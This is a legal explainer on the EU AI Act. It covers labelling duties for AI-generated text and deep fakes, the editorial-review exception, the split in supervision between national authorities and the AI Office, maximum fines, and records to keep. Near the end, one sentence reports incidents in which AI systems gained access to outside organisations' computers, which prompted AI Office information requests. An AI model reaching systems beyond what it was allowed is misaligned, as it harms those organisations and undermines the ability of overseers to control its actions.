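The duty to label text depends on its publication, purpose and subject. Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Internal company documents and private letters don't count as published. The text's purpose must be to inform, which the European Commission takes to include communicating opinions as well as facts.

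Matters of public interest range from politics and public health to cultural developments that people may debate. The Commission's examples include a summary of a town council decision, a lifestyle article about diets and disease, a listed company's report to investors and a storm warning. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It also does not cover advertising copy, unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

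With a definition this broad, most newspaper articles are covered, and what matters in practice is the exception.

### What counts as editorial review

The text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues is misleading here because it describes the text that needs a label as text with no review *and* nobody responsible. Read literally, that would exempt a publisher that accepted responsibility for articles nobody had reviewed, although the Act does not.

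The European Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. A spelling check, a quick approval, a review by another AI system or the mere existence of an editorial policy isn't enough.

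The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A newspaper that uses software to shorten approved articles for its app needs someone to check the short versions too. The same goes for translations. The July text does not require the invisible mark on AI translations, but its example of an exempt translated article is one that a person has reviewed.

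The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission also wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice. This goes beyond the wording of Article 50(4), but most publishers already do it.

The guidelines don't prescribe a particular record as proof. Publishers can point to professional standards or follow the Code, whose signatories commit to having a review policy. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may rely on their existing procedures. A policy alone isn't enough, so a careful publisher would also record who checked each article and keep the AI's draft with the published version.

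Greenberg Traurig calls the exception narrow. That is true for a corporate communications team that only proofreads, but a newspaper with working editors can use the exception to publish AI-written articles every day without telling readers. The justification is that readers can hold the publisher accountable for mistakes, even if AI wrote the first draft. This reasonably addresses the risk of false information, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether a journalist wrote the article.

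### The "AI" label and where it goes

Signatories of the Code must use an EU icon or an equivalent label. Bontcheva and colleagues say the label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", in English unless national language law prevents this. The Commission offers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. Using an icon is optional and doesn't prove compliance.

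In user tests, the basic icon did better on every measure when it appeared with a few words, such as "modified". The Code only encourages signatories to add this kind of information, but the test results suggest that deployers should include it by default.

According to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, the Code calls for a label at the start of a video and again after advertising breaks, a label near the headline of a text, and a spoken disclaimer in audio. Munch adds that the label should be embedded in the content unless the interface can display it on top. This matters for pictures because saving an image leaves its caption behind.

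The July text likewise calls for repeated notices where people may join late, as with a live broadcast. Deployers can use a large platform's labelling tool if the result is clear enough. Greenberg Traurig warns deployers not to rely on labels that a platform adds automatically. This is sensible because the platform may miss the deep fake, and the deployer remains responsible for labelling it.

Most of the news publishers on the European Commission's November list of signatories are Lithuanian or Greek, including Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia. Other publishers may see little reason to sign if their editors already review every text, though they still have to label deep fakes.

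### What changed between May and July

| Point | Transparency draft (May) | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Private person's political deep fake on social media | Label | No label |
| Audience to consider | Anyone likely to see it at some point | Only the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee |
| Ordinary film effects and backgrounds | Not addressed separately | Usually not deep fakes |
| Flattering AI product images | Not mentioned | Deep fakes if they can mislead buyers |
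| Text meant to entertain | Outside the duty | No general exclusion, but fantasy novels remain outside |
| Human review | Examination of the substance | Also fact-checking, and no substantive AI changes afterwards |
| Editorial contact | A named person or organisation | A function, such as the editor-in-chief, is enough |
| Material from before 2 August 2026 | No label if already available by then | No label for deep fakes made by then; text needs one if published later |

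Strangely, the last change lets a company that made a deep fake in July 2026 publish it for the first time in 2027 without a label, while an unreviewed article from the same week would need one. Article 50(4) contains no such distinction, and a deep fake misleads people when they see it, regardless of when it was made.

### A newspaper's election coverage

Suppose a newspaper uses AI to draft an article comparing the parties' tax plans. The article is published text on a matter of public interest, but it needs no label if the political editor checks the figures against the manifestos, corrects the draft and approves it, and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. If the editor only corrects the punctuation, the article needs a label near the headline. If an AI tool later adds a summary at the top, someone has to review the summary too, or the newspaper has to label it.

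The website also offers an audio version. If it uses a clone of the political correspondent's voice, it is a deep fake, much like the Commission's podcast example. A realistic voice that belongs to nobody is probably a deep fake too on the Commission's broad reading of "existing", because listeners may think a person recorded it. An obviously robotic voice is not a deep fake.

The exception for text reviewed by an editor doesn't cover audio, so the article can appear without a label, but a recording of it in a realistic AI voice still needs one. The newspaper should open the recording with a sentence such as "An AI-generated voice is reading this article" and should get the correspondent's consent before cloning their voice.

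Finally, the newspaper publishes an AI image of the finance minister selling the parliament building at a flea market. A photorealistic image may well be a deep fake, since a minister could stand at a market stall, but a cartoon would not be. On the satire page, where the joke is evident, a short credit such as "Satirical image made with AI" should be enough for the photorealistic image. If the newspaper used that image to illustrate the tax article, readers might take it for a real publicity stunt, and it would need the ordinary label.

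The newspaper should put the label inside the image before posting it on its own social media accounts, where people will see the image without the satire page around it. If a reader then crops out the label and shares the image privately, the reader has no duty to restore the label, and the newspaper doesn't have to track down every copy.

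## Knowing who checks the decision and what a mistake costs

A company that misclassifies a hiring tool or fails to label a deep fake usually answers to a national market surveillance authority. The main exceptions are companies that build both models and products, and very large online platforms, because the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many of their systems.

### National authorities and the AI Office

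A country can have several market surveillance authorities. Under Article 74 of the Act (reproduced with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the body that already checks lifts or medical devices normally also checks the high-risk AI in them. Financial supervisors check the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use to provide financial services. Data protection authorities, or similarly independent bodies, check high-risk systems for policing, migration, justice and elections.

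A bank can have two supervisors. The financial supervisor checks its credit-scoring system, but Article 74 of the AI Act gives that supervisor authority only over high-risk systems, so another authority may check whether the bank's phone agent tells callers that it is an AI.

Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
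- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act

The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities: AI related to products covered by Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves. The second group has no exceptions.

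The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. It applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions, so read literally, the exception would never apply to the police. The legislators probably meant this condition to apply only to financial institutions, since recital 31 of the Omnibus leaves systems with national authorities where a sector has its own supervision.

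The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

### Three systems and their supervisors

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A chat assistant that a hotel group buys from the company that trained the underlying model | AI Office | National authority |
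| A shortlisting tool that a consultancy builds on the same model and sells to the hotel group | National authority | National authority |
| An image generator that a very large social network develops and builds into its service | AI Office | AI Office for the network itself, a national authority for a business that advertises with it |

If the hotel group turned the chat assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, the AI Office would decide whether the vendor's materials had already made the assistant high-risk, and a national authority would decide whether the hotel group had become the provider. If the AI Office found that the vendor had excluded hiring, and the national authority found that the group had changed nothing and was still a deployer, nobody would have a provider's duties. The two authorities have to cooperate, but Article 75 contains no procedure for settling that disagreement.

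A national authority that checks the consultancy's tool may need information that only the model's developer has. If the authority can't get this information itself, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant.

The third case changes if the social network embeds another company's generator and is only its deployer. The AI Office then supervises the other company, but under the wording of Article 75(1), a national authority supervises the network. This is odd because recital 32 justifies the AI Office's role by the reach of such platforms. A network that offers the generator under its own name may become a provider and so avoid this split in supervision.

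If a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the rules, the authority can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

### What the AI Office can do

EU legislators gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and added detailed rules on how to use them. The office can request information, order a company to explain its system or preserve data, and inspect business premises. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the office must apply for it.

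A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of finding a breach. If a company ignores certain orders, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Office can also recover the cost of supervising a company that broke the rules.

The AI Office can fine a company up to the ceiling in Article 99(4) for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. For national authorities, that ceiling covers only the provisions listed in that article, and national law sets the penalties for breaching the others. The duty to register an exempt system isn't on the list, for example, so the maximum fine for breaching it can depend on who supervises the provider.

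### Challenging a claim that a system is not high-risk

Suppose the vendor of the suitability summariser described earlier registers it as a preparatory tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority can challenge that claim under Article 80:

1. The authority needs sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk. It can find this in the EU database or in a complaint, which anyone may submit under Article 85.
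2. It evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the vendor to comply and can set a deadline. The vendor must correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the vendor doesn't comply in time, it faces a fine, and the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object to such a measure.

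Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. This suggests that a provider that made an honest mistake can correct it before being fined. But the article doesn't expressly rule out a fine for the time before the correction, when the provider was selling a high-risk system without meeting its duties.

Article 80 covers only providers that claim the exemption. If a provider decided that its system had no listed use, the authority would probably rely on Article 79, which covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider would then have at most 15 working days to correct the problem. Few companies could build a risk management system and complete a conformity assessment in three weeks, so the provider would probably have to withdraw the product. A provider that is unsure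 whether its system has a listed use therefore has a practical reason to document and register an exemption, if the system meets one of the conditions.

### What authorities can enforce before December 2027

Article 80 has little effect today because the classification rules don't apply yet. For example, an authority can't yet fine a company for wrongly deciding that its recruitment software is not high-risk.

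Since 2 August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the bans and the transparency duties, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Office and national authorities share this work with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own institutions. An authority could therefore act now against a recruitment chatbot that conceals that it is an AI, but not against the same chatbot for ranking applicants on poor data.

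### Calculating the maximum fine

Article 99(4) caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the main high-risk duties and of Article 50. Article 99(5) caps them at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The cap is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) it is the lower.

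The Omnibus extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The extension does not cover banned practices, where the ceiling is €35 million or 7%.

| Breach | SME, turnover €20 million | Small mid-cap, turnover €120 million | Large company, turnover €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk or transparency duties | €600,000 | €3.6 million | €60 million |
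| Incorrect information | €200,000 | €1.2 million | €20 million |
| Banned practices | €1.4 million | €35 million | €140 million |

The small mid-cap's fine is capped at €3.6 million, because 3% of its €120 million annual turnover is less than €15 million. Before the Omnibus, the same company could have faced a fine of €15 million for a missing chatbot notice. For a banned practice, the higher figure still applies, so the cap is €35 million, or 29% of its turnover, rather than the €8.4 million that 7% would give.

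Under the new rule, the maximum fine also jumps sharply when the company outgrows the mid-cap class. If its turnover is then €160 million, the maximum for breaching a transparency duty rises to €15 million, even though 3% of that turnover is €4.8 million.

These are maximum amounts. Under Article 99(7), authorities must consider factors such as the harm, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and how well it cooperated. Each country also decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a welfare office and its private supplier could face very different penalties for similar failures.

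### What relying on a draft is worth

Commission guidelines don't bind courts, but two provisions give them a role in enforcement. Article 80 makes them part of the test for exempt systems, and Article 99(1) requires member states to take guidelines issued under Article 96 into account when they set and enforce penalties. The Omnibus reworded Article 99(1) but kept that requirement.

The transparency guidelines now count for this purpose because the Commission has adopted them under Article 96. The Commission hasn't finalized the classification draft, so a company that follows one of its examples can't demand that an authority take the example into account.

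The draft still has some value as evidence. A provider that compared its product with a published example and wrote down its reasons can more easily show that it wasn't negligent than one that never looked. The draft will be weaker evidence once the final text appears, especially if the Commission changes the example, so the provider should record which version it used and check the classification again when the Commission adopts the final text.

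### Authorities and enforcement so far

By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that oversee certifiers, according to the Future of Life Institute. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had appointed one of the two or made proposals or announcements, and six had designated neither.

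In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed no national contact point for four of those nine countries. Denmark's position is also unclear. The Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, says the country had not yet designated a national supervisor. The 2025 law may not cover all the duties that began in August 2026.

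More countries have probably designated an authority since June. Germany was still waiting for its parliament then, but *Single Point of Contact*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, now describes the tasks of a national contact point and gives its address. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against countries that fail to designate an authority.

The lack of a market surveillance authority also weakens the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. All 27 countries have named these bodies. Under the original Act, they could request a company's AI documentation directly, but the amended Article 77 sends their requests through the market surveillance authority. In a country without one, they have no authority to send requests to under the AI Act, although they keep any powers under other laws.

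No authority appears to have announced an investigation or decision under Article 50 by early December 2026. The known enforcement concerns general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies.

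In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had requested information about matters such as security and how model use is monitored. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic systems had gained access to outside organisations' computers. A request for information is an earlier and milder step than an investigation, the term Constantin (2026) uses in *AI must remain under human direction*. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

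The AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on 17 September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). But the detailed procedure for AI Office cases against AI systems was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Staffing may also limit enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

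### Records to keep

Some records are compulsory only once the high-risk rules apply. Others are worth keeping now because a company can't easily recreate them later. A provider should keep:

| Provider's record | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of instructions, contracts, web pages and advertisements | 3(12) | Useful now, to prove the intended purpose |
| Reasons for the classification and the version of the guidelines used | 6(4), 99(7) | Required later for exempt systems, useful for all others |
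| Date of the first sale and a history of design changes | 111(2) | Useful now, to prove that an older system is protected |
| Copies of AI notices and test results for machine-readable marks | 50(1), 50(2) | Useful now, to prove compliance |
| Technical and quality management documents | 11, 17, 18 | Required later, for ten years after the system enters the market |
| Automatic logs under the provider's control | 12, 19 | Required later, for at least six months |
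| Written agreements with suppliers | 25(4) | Required later |
| Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | 72, 73 | Required later, with most incident reports due within 15 days |

A deployer needs fewer documents, but some of them protect it from taking on a provider's duties:

| Deployer's record | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's terms at purchase and a description of the actual use | 25(1)(c) | Useful now, to show that the deployer hasn't changed the purpose |
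| Photographs of signs, copies of labels and proof of editorial review | 50(3), 50(4) | Useful now, to prove compliance |
| Names and training of the people who oversee the system | 26(2) | Useful later, to prove human oversight |
| Automatic logs under the deployer's control | 26(6) | Required later, for at least six months |
| Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | 27 | Required later for public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders and life and health insurers |
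| The system's role in each important decision | 86 | Useful later, for explaining decisions to the people affected |

The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, so a company that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum may lose the evidence that its system worked properly. But data protection law limits how long the company can keep personal data, so it should set a retention period for each type of log and write down the reason.
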